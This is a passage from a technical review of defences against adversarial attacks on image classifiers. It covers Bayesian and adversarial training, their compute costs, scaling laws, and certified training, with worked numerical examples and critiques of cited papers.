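where α is the step size and ξ_t is fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign term makes the true label less probable, and the noise gives a different attack on every run. The program also draws α from a rescaled Beta distribution, which rules out very small and very large values, and draws the number of steps from a Poisson distribution. It can toss a coin between two kinds of attack as well.

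With α = 0.01, the deliberate part of a step moves each pixel by 0.01, while the random noise has a standard deviation of 0.14. The attack still works because the noise mostly cancels out over 784 features.

These steps are based on Langevin dynamics, which samples from a distribution by following the gradient of its logarithm and adding noise of a matching size. The attack keeps only the sign of the gradient, so it doesn't sample exactly from the distribution that ordinary Langevin steps would produce. This difference would matter to an inference-time method that has to score p(x'|x), but in training the program only has to run and produce realistic attacks.

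The parameters get similar treatment. Ordinary training would climb J until it reached a single best θ. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds noise to every update:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta_t) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi_t$$

Here η is the learning rate, and the program estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples. With small enough steps, θ moves around the region of good settings and spends the most time where J is highest. The developer saves K settings along the way, and the deployed classifier averages their predictions. In the thesis, these settings also represent the attacker's uncertainty about the classifier. A real attacker may not know the exact parameters, so each simulated attack targets one plausible network.

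### What the energy gap measures

On MNIST digits, Gallego and colleagues measured how much more probability a network assigns to attacked images than to clean ones. A positive difference means that the attacked images have lower energy and therefore higher density.

| Training | Energy gap | Typical density of attacked image ÷ clean image |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.204 | 9.1 |
| Adversarial training | 1.763 | 5.8 |
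| Four-term objective | 0.070 | 1.07 |

It may seem odd that attacked images should look more probable than real digits, but the loss function explains it. The loss on an image is the log-sum of the scores minus the score of the true label:

$$L(\theta, x, y) = \log \sum_k \exp f_\theta(x)[k] - f_\theta(x)[y]$$

An untargeted attack, which seeks any wrong answer, raises L partly by raising the log-sum, which equals the log density up to a constant. A targeted attack, which seeks one particular wrong label, lowers the loss for that label, and this pushes the log-sum down. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues found both effects while studying adversarial training in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*. Untargeted attacks produced images with lower energy (a higher log-sum) than the originals, and targeted attacks produced images with higher energy. The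 sign of the gap in the table is therefore credible, but only for untargeted attacks.

A small energy gap is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, and judging the defence requires its accuracy under attack. Adding the same number to every score leaves the label probabilities unchanged, because the softmax cancels it out. Scores of 3 and 1 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of 5 and 3, yet an image with the second pair of scores has e², or about 7.4, times the density of an image with the first. A sufficiently flexible network could therefore close the gap by shifting its scores, without correcting a single misclassified digit. The four-term objective also penalises the gap directly, so the value of 0.070 mainly confirms that training reduced a quantity it was designed to reduce.

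### Equal densities don't reverse an attack

The density condition has a theoretical purpose. Gallego and colleagues reason that if p(x) ≈ p(x'), then p(x|x') ≈ p(x'|x), so that drawing attacks forwards would be almost the same as drawing origins backwards. The step does not follow from Bayes' rule, which is easier to see with a subscript for each distribution:

$$p(x \mid x') = p(x' \mid x)\, \frac{p_{\text{clean}}(x)}{p_{\text{attacked}}(x')}, \qquad p_{\text{attacked}}(x') = \int p(x' \mid z)\, p_{\text{clean}}(z)\, dz$$

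The denominator is the density of x' among inputs after attack, while the paper's condition concerns p_clean(x'), the density of x' among clean inputs. The two can be very different, since attackers may produce x' often even if it is rare in clean data.

Suppose there are only two clean inputs, a and b, each with a probability of one half. The attacker always turns a into b and leaves b alone, so the forward probability of turning a into b is 1. But when b arrives, it is equally likely to have started as a or as b. The backward probability that it started as a is therefore one half, even though a and b have equal clean densities. If ten equally common inputs all became b, each would have a forward probability of 1 and a backward probability of a tenth. The ten forward probabilities add up to 10, so they can't be a distribution over origins.

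Approximating p(x|x') by p(x'|x) would be accurate if p_clean(x) were close to p_attacked(x'). For example, randomised smoothing assumes symmetric noise and a flat prior. Under these assumptions, the attack leaves the overall distribution of inputs unchanged, so p(x|x') equals p(x'|x). Attackers who push images towards particular mistakes will probably change that distribution.

Another problem is that p(x|θ) is a density inside the classifier. Training can change it freely, but how often real people write a given digit doesn't depend on θ. Making the model's densities equal therefore gives no information about the frequencies that Bayes' rule requires.

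The defence doesn't depend on this argument, because training on simulated pairs is a valid way to learn p(y|x') whether or not forward and backward probabilities agree. The density term is then a regulariser, an extra penalty that may or may not help.

### The simpler version and its results

The thesis, which came a year later, drops the density terms. Its objective is the ordinary log-likelihood plus the log-prior, evaluated on equal numbers of clean and attacked examples. Gallego Alcalá tested it on MNIST with a two-layer network, training for five passes over 50,000 digits and measuring accuracy on another 10,000. The undefended network's accuracy fell to around 50% under the strongest FGSM attack. The new method was more accurate than adversarial training under both FGSM and PGD, and the gap widened as the attacks became stronger.

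However, the comparison changes several things at once. The new method uses random attacks, averages over several parameter settings and mixes in clean digits, so the curves don't show which of these helped. They do suggest that a good result doesn't require the density terms.

More surprisingly, the thesis reports that two spam filters were more accurate on attacked email after robust training (94.6% and 96.0%) than they had been on clean email before it (93.1% and 93.7%). The thesis suggests that simulated attacks act as a regulariser and prevent overfitting. Another possible reason is that the attacker altered only spam. Training on altered spam can teach a filter that the inserted words are themselves a sign of spam, as in the example where the correct probability rose from 0.55 to 0.60. From the thesis's description, the test attacks also seem to have targeted the original filters and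 not the robust ones. If so, an attacker who adapted to the new filters would probably have done more damage.

The thesis claims that its SGLD updates sample from a posterior given a mixture of clean and attacked data. Its proof treats this mixture as a fixed data set. But in the algorithm the attacks depend on the current parameters θ, so the data change whenever θ does, and there is no single data set on which to condition the posterior. A cleaner approach is to include the attack in the probability model from the start.

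### Putting the attack inside the likelihood

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* does this by giving every training example an imaginary attacked version x'_i. In the model, a clean input x_i comes from some distribution with parameters φ, an attacker turns it into x'_i, and the label y_i then depends on x'_i. The developer observes x_i and y_i but not x'_i, so the likelihood of the label averages over it:

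$$p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta) = \int p(y_i \mid x_i', \theta)\, p(x_i' \mid x_i, \theta)\, dx_i'$$

The paper prints x_i instead of x'_i in the first factor under the integral, which must be a misprint. With x_i there, the factor would not depend on x'_i, so the attack probabilities would integrate to 1 and the attack would disappear from the model. The paper's next equation correctly uses x'_i.

Suppose an attacker leaves a digit unchanged with probability 0.6 and otherwise makes one particular change. If one setting of θ gives the true label a probability of 0.95 on the clean digit and 0.20 on the altered one, its likelihood is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.65. A more robust setting, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.80, has a likelihood of 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.86. The posterior therefore gives more weight to the robust setting, even though that setting gives the true label a slightly lower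 probability on the clean digit.

Multiplying these likelihoods by the density of the inputs and by independent priors on θ and φ gives the posterior:

$$p(\theta, \varphi \mid D) \propto \Big[p(\theta) \prod_i \mathbb{E}_{x_i' \mid x_i, \theta}\, p(y_i \mid x_i', \theta)\Big] \times \Big[p(\varphi) \prod_i p(x_i \mid \varphi)\Big]$$

The left-hand bracket contains only θ and the right-hand bracket only φ. The developer can ignore φ during training because it isn't used to predict labels. Protection at inference time requires p(x|φ), a generative model of the inputs, to weigh the possible origins of x'. Protection at training time doesn't need this model because the developer already has the clean images from which the attack starts.

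Normalising the left-hand bracket gives the robust posterior. The deployed classifier averages p(y|x', θ) over draws from it, just as an unprotected Bayesian classifier averages over the ordinary posterior. This assumes that a single attacked input adds almost no information about θ. The offline inference-time estimator relies on the same approximation.

### Fitting the robust posterior

Computing the robust posterior exactly is impossible for a neural network, since each training example contributes its own integral. Arce and colleagues use variational inference, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q_ψ(θ) and adjusts ψ to make the two as similar as possible. In their experiments, q_ψ gives each parameter an independent Gaussian distribution, so ψ holds a mean and a spread for every weight in the network. The quantity to maximise is the evidence lower bound:

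$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q_\psi}\Big[\sum_i \log \mathbb{E}_{x_i' \mid x_i, \theta}\, p(y_i \mid x_i', \theta)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\psi(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

The sum rewards settings that explain the labels under attack. The KL term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalises q_ψ for moving away from the prior.

The logarithm of an average causes trouble here. If a program estimates the average from a few simulated attacks and then takes the logarithm, the result is too low on average, and its gradient is biased. Jensen's inequality offers a way out. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs:

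$$\log \mathbb{E}_{x_i' \mid x_i, \theta}\, p(y_i \mid x_i', \theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i' \mid x_i, \theta}\, \log p(y_i \mid x_i', \theta)$$

Replacing the left side with the right gives a lower objective that a program can estimate without bias, even from one attack per image. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Draw a setting of θ from q_ψ by adding scaled random noise to the mean weights.
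2. Attack each image in the batch against this θ, using new random numbers for the attack.
3. Compute log p(y_i|x'_i, θ) for the attacked images.
4. Subtract the KL term, and update ψ along the gradient.

The program has to express both the parameters and the attack as ordinary functions of random numbers, so that gradients can pass through them. Adding Gaussian noise to the result of a gradient attack meets this requirement.

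The replacement also changes what the network learns. Take two equally likely attacks on the same image. One fails, and the true label keeps a probability of 0.9. The other succeeds, and it drops to 0.1. The objectives differ in how much each attack contributes to the gradient of the log probabilities:

| Objective | Weight on the failed attack | Weight on the successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the average (exact likelihood) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
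| Average of the logs (Jensen bound) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worst case | 0 | 1 |

The exact likelihood gives the most weight to attacks that the network already resists. Suppose one network gives the true label a probability of 0.9 under one attack and 0.1 under another, while a second network gives it 0.45 under both. The exact likelihood ranks the first network higher because its average probability is 0.50, against 0.45 for the second. The Jensen bound ranks the second higher because it averages the log probabilities, which gives −0.80 for the second network and −1.20 for the first. For a defender who wants few successful attacks, the bound may well be a better objective than the exact likelihood. Arce and colleagues also describe an estimator for the exact version, which simulates K attacks per image for each draw of θ and weights them as in the top row of the table. Its bias disappears only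 as the number of simulations grows.

### Adversarial training as a special case

Ordinary adversarial training prepares for the single most damaging attack within the budget ε. Its objective is a minimum over parameters of a maximum over attacks:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert x' - x_i \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y_i)$$

The inner maximum represents an attacker who knows θ and picks the worst x' for each image, and the outer minimum represents a developer who chooses θ expecting this attack. In practice, the program approximates the inner maximum with PGD, treats the resulting x' as fixed and takes an ordinary training step on it. If PGD finds a poor attack, the network trains against a weaker attacker than the one in the objective.

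This objective follows from the robust posterior in four moves. The proof by Arce and colleagues starts by replacing the attack model with a point mass, so that all the probability falls on the worst attack x*_i. The average over attacks then has only one term:

$$\log p(\theta \mid D) = \log p(\theta) + \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i^*, \theta) + \text{constant}$$

Next, the developer keeps only the most probable θ instead of the whole distribution. If the prior is flat, log p(θ) is constant and can be ignored. Defining the loss L as −log p(y|x, θ) then turns the maximisation into the min-max problem above. With FGSM in place of PGD, the point mass is at the result of a single gradient step.

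The derivation shows that adversarial training assumes certainty about both what the attacker will do and the parameters. A defender who is unsure what the attacker will do can spread the probability over several attacks. For example, the paper's MIX model is trained with only random noise added to 40% of the digits and a one-step attack applied to the other 60%. The attacked digits are divided equally between three goals: raising the usual loss, raising a different loss taken from an attack by Carlini and Wagner, and making the network uncertain. All three attacks use an L2 budget of 1.

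Another option is to train a second neural network as the attacker. It takes the clean image and its label and outputs a mean change and a spread for each pixel. The training program draws a change from this distribution. Training alternates between updating the attacker's parameters to increase the classifier's loss and updating the classifier's parameters to reduce it.

Training on a broader mixture of attacks protects against additional attacks only if the mixture includes something similar to them. Gallego Alcalá points out that training against PGD doesn't give full protection, and cites an attack that changes a single pixel. A large change to one pixel lies outside a small L-infinity budget, so even a perfect solution to the min-max problem wouldn't guarantee protection against it.

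Some penalties used with adversarial training also fit the framework. Adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between the network's scores for the clean and attacked versions of an image. Arce and colleagues obtain this penalty by replacing the flat prior with one that favours parameters that keep these differences small. The replacement is not strictly a prior, because it depends on the training images. The penalty is also stronger than the density condition of the four-term objective, because equal scores imply equal densities, but not the reverse.

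### A label that depends on the attack

Moving protection into training avoids the hard step by changing what the label depends on. For inference-time protection, the clean input determines both the label and the attack, so a virus is still a virus after its author disguises it. In the training-time model, the label depends on the attacked input, as if the file were labeled only after it was disguised.

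This assumption is usually false if taken literally, since someone who alters a photograph of a stop sign doesn't change what the sign is. It is still useful for modelling because it makes the network assign the original label to every simulated x', which is what the developer wants. This does little harm when the changes are small and the images are clear, because the original label is still correct for the attacked image. The assumption is less suitable when x' could have come from originals with different labels, because p(y|x') then has to reflect how common those originals are.

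The Bayesian interpretation is also circular for attacks such as FGSM, which use the true label to decide which way to push the image, because in the model the label doesn't exist until after the attack. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 on a clean image. If the first label is true, the simulated attack lowers its probability to 0.3. If the second is true, a different attack lowers its probability to 0.2. These two likelihoods add up to 0.5 instead of 1, so they don't form a probability distribution. The objective is still a sensible loss function, but it is only approximately a Bayesian likelihood. An attack avoids this problem if it uses the network's own prediction instead of the true label, or if it simply makes the network uncertain.

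### The two protections give different predictions

Arce and colleagues prove that the difference is more than a matter of interpretation, using an example with a single feature. The clean input x has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0. The attacker adds independent Gaussian noise to get x' (their version also allows rescaling x, which is omitted here). The label y is a number equal to θx plus more Gaussian noise. Let all variances, including that of the prior on θ, equal 1, and let the training data consist of one clean pair, x = 1 and y = 1.

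With inference-time protection, the posterior for θ has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5. When x' arrives, half of its variation comes from the clean input and half from the attack, so the best guess for x is 0.5x', with a variance of 0.5. The prediction for y has

$$\text{mean} = 0.5 \times 0.5\,x' = 0.25\,x', \qquad \text{variance} = 1 + 0.125\,x'^2 + 0.375$$

The last term, 0.375, comes from not knowing the clean input.

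With training-time protection, the label in the training pair depends on a noisy version of x = 1. The simulated noise is multiplied by θ before it reaches the label, so the likelihood is Gaussian with mean θ and variance 1 + θ². The posterior no longer has a simple formula, but numerical integration gives a mean of 0.274 and a variance of 0.658. The classifier then uses x' directly, so the prediction has a mean of 0.274x' and a variance of 1 + 0.658x'².

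| Observed x' | Inference time: mean, variance | Training time: mean, variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1.38 | 0, 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.25, 1.50 | 0.27, 1.66 |
| 2 | 0.50, 1.88 | 0.55, 3.63 |

The means happen to be close, but the variances differ. At x' = 0, inference-time protection accounts for the possibility that the clean input wasn't 0, while training-time protection treats 0 as the input that produced the label. The general proof uses the same difference. Only the inference-time variance includes a constant for uncertainty about the clean input x, so the two can agree at every x' only if that constant is zero, which happens only when x' determines x exactly.

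More data would not remove the difference. Suppose the developer has unlimited clean pairs and the true θ is 1. Inference-time protection learns θ = 1 and predicts 0.5x', which is the correct average of y given x' if the label depends on the clean input. Maximizing the exact training-time likelihood gives θ = 0.755, the solution of θ³ + θ² = 1, and a prediction of 0.755x'. This θ is below 1 because the simulated noise adds spread to the labels under the model, but the clean training labels lack that extra spread.

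Under the Jensen bound, by contrast, the training-time answer is 0.5x', the same as at inference time. The bound reduces here to ordinary regression of y on simulated attacked inputs, which learns the correct average without inverting the attack. The variance is still too small, at 1 instead of 1.5, because the example fixes the label noise in advance. A classifier has no such separate noise setting, and it can express extra uncertainty by giving the labels more even probabilities.

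## What does robust training cost on images?

In adversarial training, most of the extra computation goes into generating new attacks as θ changes.

### Counting the passes

An ordinary training step on a batch of images takes a forward pass, which computes the network's scores, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Training with a K-step PGD attack adds a forward and a backward pass for each attack step, followed by an ordinary training step on the attacked images. Each batch therefore requires K + 1 gradient computations instead of one, or 11 if K = 10. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses this rule to compare training methods.

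The total arithmetic grows by less than a factor of 11, because an attack needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as one forward pass when it computes only the image gradient, and about as much as two in a normal training step. The table applies these estimates to a batch, with one forward pass as the unit.

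| Work on one batch | Ordinary training | PGD, K = 10 | PGD, K = 10, with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the attack | 0 | 20 | 21 |
| Forward passes for the loss | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Backward pass for the weights | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 23 | 27 |
| Relative to ordinary training | 1 | 7.7 | 9 |

TRADES is a popular loss function that rewards correct labels on clean images and penalises differences between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions. Training with it requires running the network on both versions of every image, which explains the higher total. Bartoldson and colleagues measured the same factor of 27 in their own training program.

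### Reusing the gradient

Shafahi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, reduce this computation by getting the gradients for both the image and the weights from a single backward pass, so their program takes an attack step and a training step together. It repeats this N times on the same batch, which lets the attack build up while the weights change. To keep the total computation constant, it divides the number of epochs (passes through the training data) by N. With N = 8, it runs 25 epochs instead of 200 and processes each batch eight times per epoch.

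The program also starts each batch with the perturbation from the previous one instead of resetting it to zero. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a newer fast method, connects this choice to universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many images.

Shafahi and colleagues described the computation needed for free training as "nearly equal to natural training". However, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, pointed out that the method still took over 10 hours on CIFAR-10 and two days on ImageNet, while standard training could finish in minutes on CIFAR-10 and hours on ImageNet. Both descriptions can be right, because free training takes about as long as ordinary training with the same total number of passes, but a well-tuned ordinary run can finish much sooner.

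Free training still produced a moderately robust network with less computation. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that a large convolutional network trained this way with N = 8 reached 85.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 46.1% under attack.

### When one attack step stops working

Wong and colleagues suspected that free training worked mainly because each attack started from a perturbation left over from the previous batch, and that a random starting point might work just as well. They therefore returned to FGSM, the one-step attack, and added a random change to each image before the step. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that this gave results comparable to PGD training, even against strong attacks. With K = 1, a batch takes about 5 units of arithmetic, compared with 23 for ten-step PGD and 3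 for ordinary training.

One-step training can fail suddenly, though, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. The network remains accurate under the one-step attack used in training but loses almost all its accuracy under PGD. In an experiment in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025), one-step training with a random start and a budget of 16 brightness levels out of 255 collapsed in the ninth epoch.

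An example with one pixel shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at the pixel's clean value, rises to 3.0 after a change of 8 levels, and falls back to 0.1 after a change of 16. FGSM jumps the full 16 levels, where the loss is 0.1, so training doesn't correct the peak. PGD moves in small steps and finds the peak at 8. One-step training penalises high loss only where the jump ends, so the network can reduce its training loss while leaving a peak in between. A random start varies where the jumps end, which makes training less likely to miss such peaks, but they can still occur.

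Lin links the collapse to abnormal adversarial examples, which are attacked training images that fail to mislead the network. In Lin's account, training on a few of them distorts the network's decision boundary, which makes more one-step attacks fail and so produces more abnormal examples. Suppressing these examples prevented the collapse in Lin's experiments. This supports the explanation better than the rise in abnormal examples around the time of the collapse, which could also be a symptom.

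A developer who measures robustness only with FGSM won't notice the failure, but a PGD test on a small set of held-out images would reveal it with little computation. For example, ten steps on 500 images take 5,000 gradient computations, whereas one epoch of one-step training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images takes 100,000. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* also includes a variant that switches to PGD training later in the run. This variant saves less computation, but a run that collapses has to restart or go back to an earlier version of the network.

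### More images and larger networks

Robust training also needs more data than ordinary training. Suppose an input has 150,528 features, and each feature's average is +0.1 for one label and −0.1 for the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1. For each feature, which label has the positive average must be learned from the training data. The learner reverses the signs of the examples with the second label, averages all the examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

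One training example is enough for 99.99% accuracy on clean inputs. The weights are mostly noise, but the errors cancel out when the classifier adds up many features. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.05 can exploit every weight, including those that are pure noise, reducing accuracy to zero. With 25 training examples, the weights are less noisy and accuracy under the same attack is about 96%. Schmidt and colleagues reached the general conclusion in a 2018 paper, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*.

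CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers use generative models to make more. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million examples, drawn mainly from 300 million distinct synthetic images. Three generators made 100 million images each, using 18 to 20 denoising steps per image, for a total of about 5.8 billion steps. Developers can reuse these images to train other networks, so they don't have to generate new ones for every training run.

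The resulting network classified 93.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 73.7% when AutoAttack could change each feature by up to eight levels. The accuracy under attack was a record in 2024, three points above the previous best. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. That would take at least 27 days on one H100, a powerful graphics processor, at the speed Bartoldson and colleagues assume elsewhere in their paper. Real training runs take longer because they don't keep the processor fully busy.

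### What the scaling laws predict

To find out how much further this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million images. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss, which combines errors on clean and attacked images. For a fixed quality of synthetic data, one of these is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

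where N is now the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the remaining quantities are constants estimated from the experiments. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second. The constant E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data.

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with the usual estimate of 6 × N × D for language models. Adversarial training accounts for a factor of 9 in the difference. The remaining factor of about 145 arises because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image.

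The formula gives the best balance between network size and data for a fixed amount of computation. With good synthetic images, the two should grow at similar rates, so with a hundred times more computation, the network should be about nine times larger and the number of images eleven times larger. If the synthetic images are poor, extra images help less, and more of the computation should go into a larger network. Earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for the amount of data. With the same training computation as the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters, a network with 79 million reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point higher.

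Smaller networks also need less computation for inference. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that halving the best network size increases training computation by only about 10% for the same loss. Each query then takes about half as much computation. At 27 forward passes per training image, the savings offset the extra training after about 5.4 queries per training image, or 2.7 billion queries for a network trained on 500 million images. A photo service might reach this number, but most users would choose the smaller network for its speed and lower memory use.

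The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, however much computation developers use. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times more than the record run used. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 H100s or similar processors. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments and assumes that training methods stay the same, so the exact figure is unreliable. But even if it is 1,000 times too high, the computation would still be impractical.

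Part of the remaining error may come from the test itself. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. Assuming that people would label all the other images correctly, the three members' average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%. The team classified 727 of these 2,629 images as invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or look like something else. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

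The close match between 90.5% and the predicted limit may be partly a coincidence. The three people also mislabelled roughly 11% to 15% of the clean versions of these images, which alone would account for three or four points of error on the full test set, about a third of their total. But the images support the narrower conclusion that staying within an L-infinity budget doesn't always preserve what a small picture shows.

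### Costs that don't appear in the training time

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the record network classifies 93.7% of clean images correctly, while the best ordinary classifiers reach almost 100%. The loss is much larger without that network's extra data and size. A seven-layer network that Melis and colleagues adversarially trained for the same budget was 73.6% accurate on clean images and 42.0% accurate under AutoAttack.

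Adversarial training can also make a network's confidence less useful. Some systems avoid mistakes by withholding an answer when the classifier is too uncertain. Suppose one network would misclassify 50 of 100 attacked images but withholds its answer on 40 of those. Another would misclassify only 45 but withholds its answer on 20 of them. The second is more accurate under attack, yet it gives 25 wrong answers instead of 10. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) found that several leading training methods improved accuracy under attack but made networks worse at assigning high uncertainty to their mistakes. They propose a training method that reduces the problem and report that it needs no additional computation.

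A network trained against one kind of attack may need retraining for another, as Nie and colleagues found with bent images. At 27 forward passes per example, repeating the 500-million-example run would take the equivalent of 13.5 billion forward passes. The developer could save computation by continuing to train the existing network, but would still have to check that it remained robust to the old attack. An attacker running 50 steps of PGD on one image needs only about 100 forward passes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025) likewise concludes that attackers have a computational advantage, since they can often generate attacks in linear time.

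The amount of computation a percentage increase adds depends on the baseline. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to base their answers on meaningful parts of an image and reports 16% more training time. If the baseline is ten-step PGD training, which takes 7.7 times as much arithmetic as ordinary training, the extra 16% is about 1.2 ordinary training runs, compared with 0.16 of a run if the baseline is ordinary training.

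### Training a network that a program can verify

PGD training doesn't prove that stronger attacks will fail. Certified training is meant to produce networks for which a separate program, called a verifier, can prove this.

Interval bound propagation (IBP), a common technique, replaces each feature with the interval of values an attacker could give it, then calculates the interval of possible outputs for each layer. Suppose two features are both 0.5 and the attacker can change each by 0.1. A unit that calculates twice the first feature minus the second must then output a value between 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. At the last layer, the attacker cannot change the label if the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for every other label.

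The intervals are safe but often too wide. If two units copy the same feature, their difference is always zero. IBP keeps only each unit's interval, 0.4 to 0.6, so its bounds on the difference are −0.2 and 0.2. These errors accumulate from layer to layer. Training on the IBP bounds makes a network easier to verify but usually reduces its accuracy.

IBP training takes only about twice as long as ordinary training, because it computes a lower and an upper bound instead of a single value. Melis and colleagues combine it with PGD attacks and a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design. The new network learns to give attacked images the label probabilities that the teacher gives to the clean versions. With K attack steps, each batch takes about K + 2 times as long as in ordinary training, plus one forward pass through the teacher.

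The running times below are for one slice of an A100 graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. TinyImageNet consists of 64-by-64-pixel photographs.

| Data set and budget per feature | Attack steps in training | Training time | Certification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 of the brightness range | 10 | 3.3 hours | 13 minutes |
| MNIST, 0.3 of the brightness range | 1 | 1.1 hours | 15 hours |
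| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | 8 | 7.4 hours | 73 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 1 | 4.4 hours | 10 hours |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | 1 | 25 hours | 43 hours |

The training times provide a check on the pass counts. The two MNIST runs had the same number of epochs, so if an attack step took as long as a full training step, the ten-step run should have taken 3.7 times as long as the one-step run. If an attack step took two thirds as long, as the estimates by Bartoldson and colleagues imply, the ratio should have been 3.0. The actual ratio was 2.9. For the CIFAR-10 runs, after allowing for their different numbers of epochs, the two predictions are 2.1 and 1.7, and the actual ratio was 1.7. On this evidence, K + 1 correctly counts the gradient computations but somewhat overstates the time.

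In four of the five cases, certification took longer than training. The verifier first discards images that the network already misclassifies or that AutoAttack can alter to cause a misclassification. It then tries increasingly precise bounds. If these fail, it splits the problem into smaller subproblems, for up to 400 seconds per image. Exact verification is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance, and the number of subproblems can grow exponentially.

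Much of this time probably goes to images that the verifier never decides. With a budget of eight levels on CIFAR-10, 36.7% of images survived AutoAttack and the verifier certified 35.8%, which leaves about 85 of the 10,000 test images undecided. If each of them used the full 400 seconds, they would account for about 9.4 of the 10 hours. The same calculation for a budget of two levels accounts for about half of the 73 hours. A developer could shorten certification by lowering the time limit, but the verifier would then certify fewer images.

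The next table compares each teacher with the network trained for certification.

| Data set and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | Certified training | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Certified training | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
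| TinyImageNet, 1 level | Teacher | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | Certified training | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

The figures of about 0% rest on only ten images per teacher, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. The true shares could be well above zero, and a network can resist attacks even when a verifier can't prove that it does. The loss of clean accuracy is better established. Certified training lowers it by almost 20 points for the larger CIFAR-10 budget.

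These certificates apply only to the test images. The deployed network labels each new image in one forward pass, but a proof for that image requires running the verifier on it. A developer who needs proofs in deployment therefore has to do extra computation for every query, as with randomised smoothing. For the smaller CIFAR-10 budget, certification averaged about 26 seconds per test image.

### Training can be infeasible too

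Moving protection from inference into training may not make the computation feasible. Even if a small, fast, robust classifier exists, there may be no practical training program that can find it.

An artificial set of pictures can show this. Each picture contains 200 large squares, each randomly black or white, which encode a string of 200 bits. A secret rule turns this string into one of two labels. The picture also contains one pixel whose brightness is 0.51 for the first label and 0.49 for the second. The attacker can change the brightness of every pixel by up to 0.03.

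The secret rule is a pseudorandom function, a standard tool in cryptography. Anyone with its key, a secret string of 200 bits, can compute the label quickly. Under the usual cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly predict the labels of new strings better than chance, even after seeing many examples.

Ordinary training works perfectly here, because a network can learn to read the faint pixel. However, an attacker can erase that pixel's information by setting it to 0.50 in every picture. The squares survive the attack, since a change of 0.03 can't turn black into white. A classifier that contained the key could therefore compute every label correctly from the squares. But a training program that found such a classifier, or any other that did better than chance under attack, would have broken the cryptographic function.

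A few hundred examples would normally be enough in principle to identify the key, since each one rules out about half of the remaining keys. More examples wouldn't solve the problem, because the difficulty is searching through 2²⁰⁰ keys. Simulating attacks during training doesn't help either, because it only teaches the network to ignore the faint pixel.

These pictures are artificial, like the distribution that Gupta and colleagues designed, so we can learn little from them about how hard it is to train a robust classifier for photographs. People can still recognise most photographs after slight alterations, which suggests that robust classifiers for photographs exist, but not that training on labelled images can find one with a practical amount of computation.

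## What does a Bayesian treatment add in computation and modelling?

The training compute discussed so far is for networks with a single setting of the parameters θ. A Bayesian classifier averages over many settings, so the developer has to approximate the posterior p(θ|D), store the result and use it for every query. A Bayesian defence also needs a probability model of the attacker, which more computing power can't provide.

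### The price of a posterior

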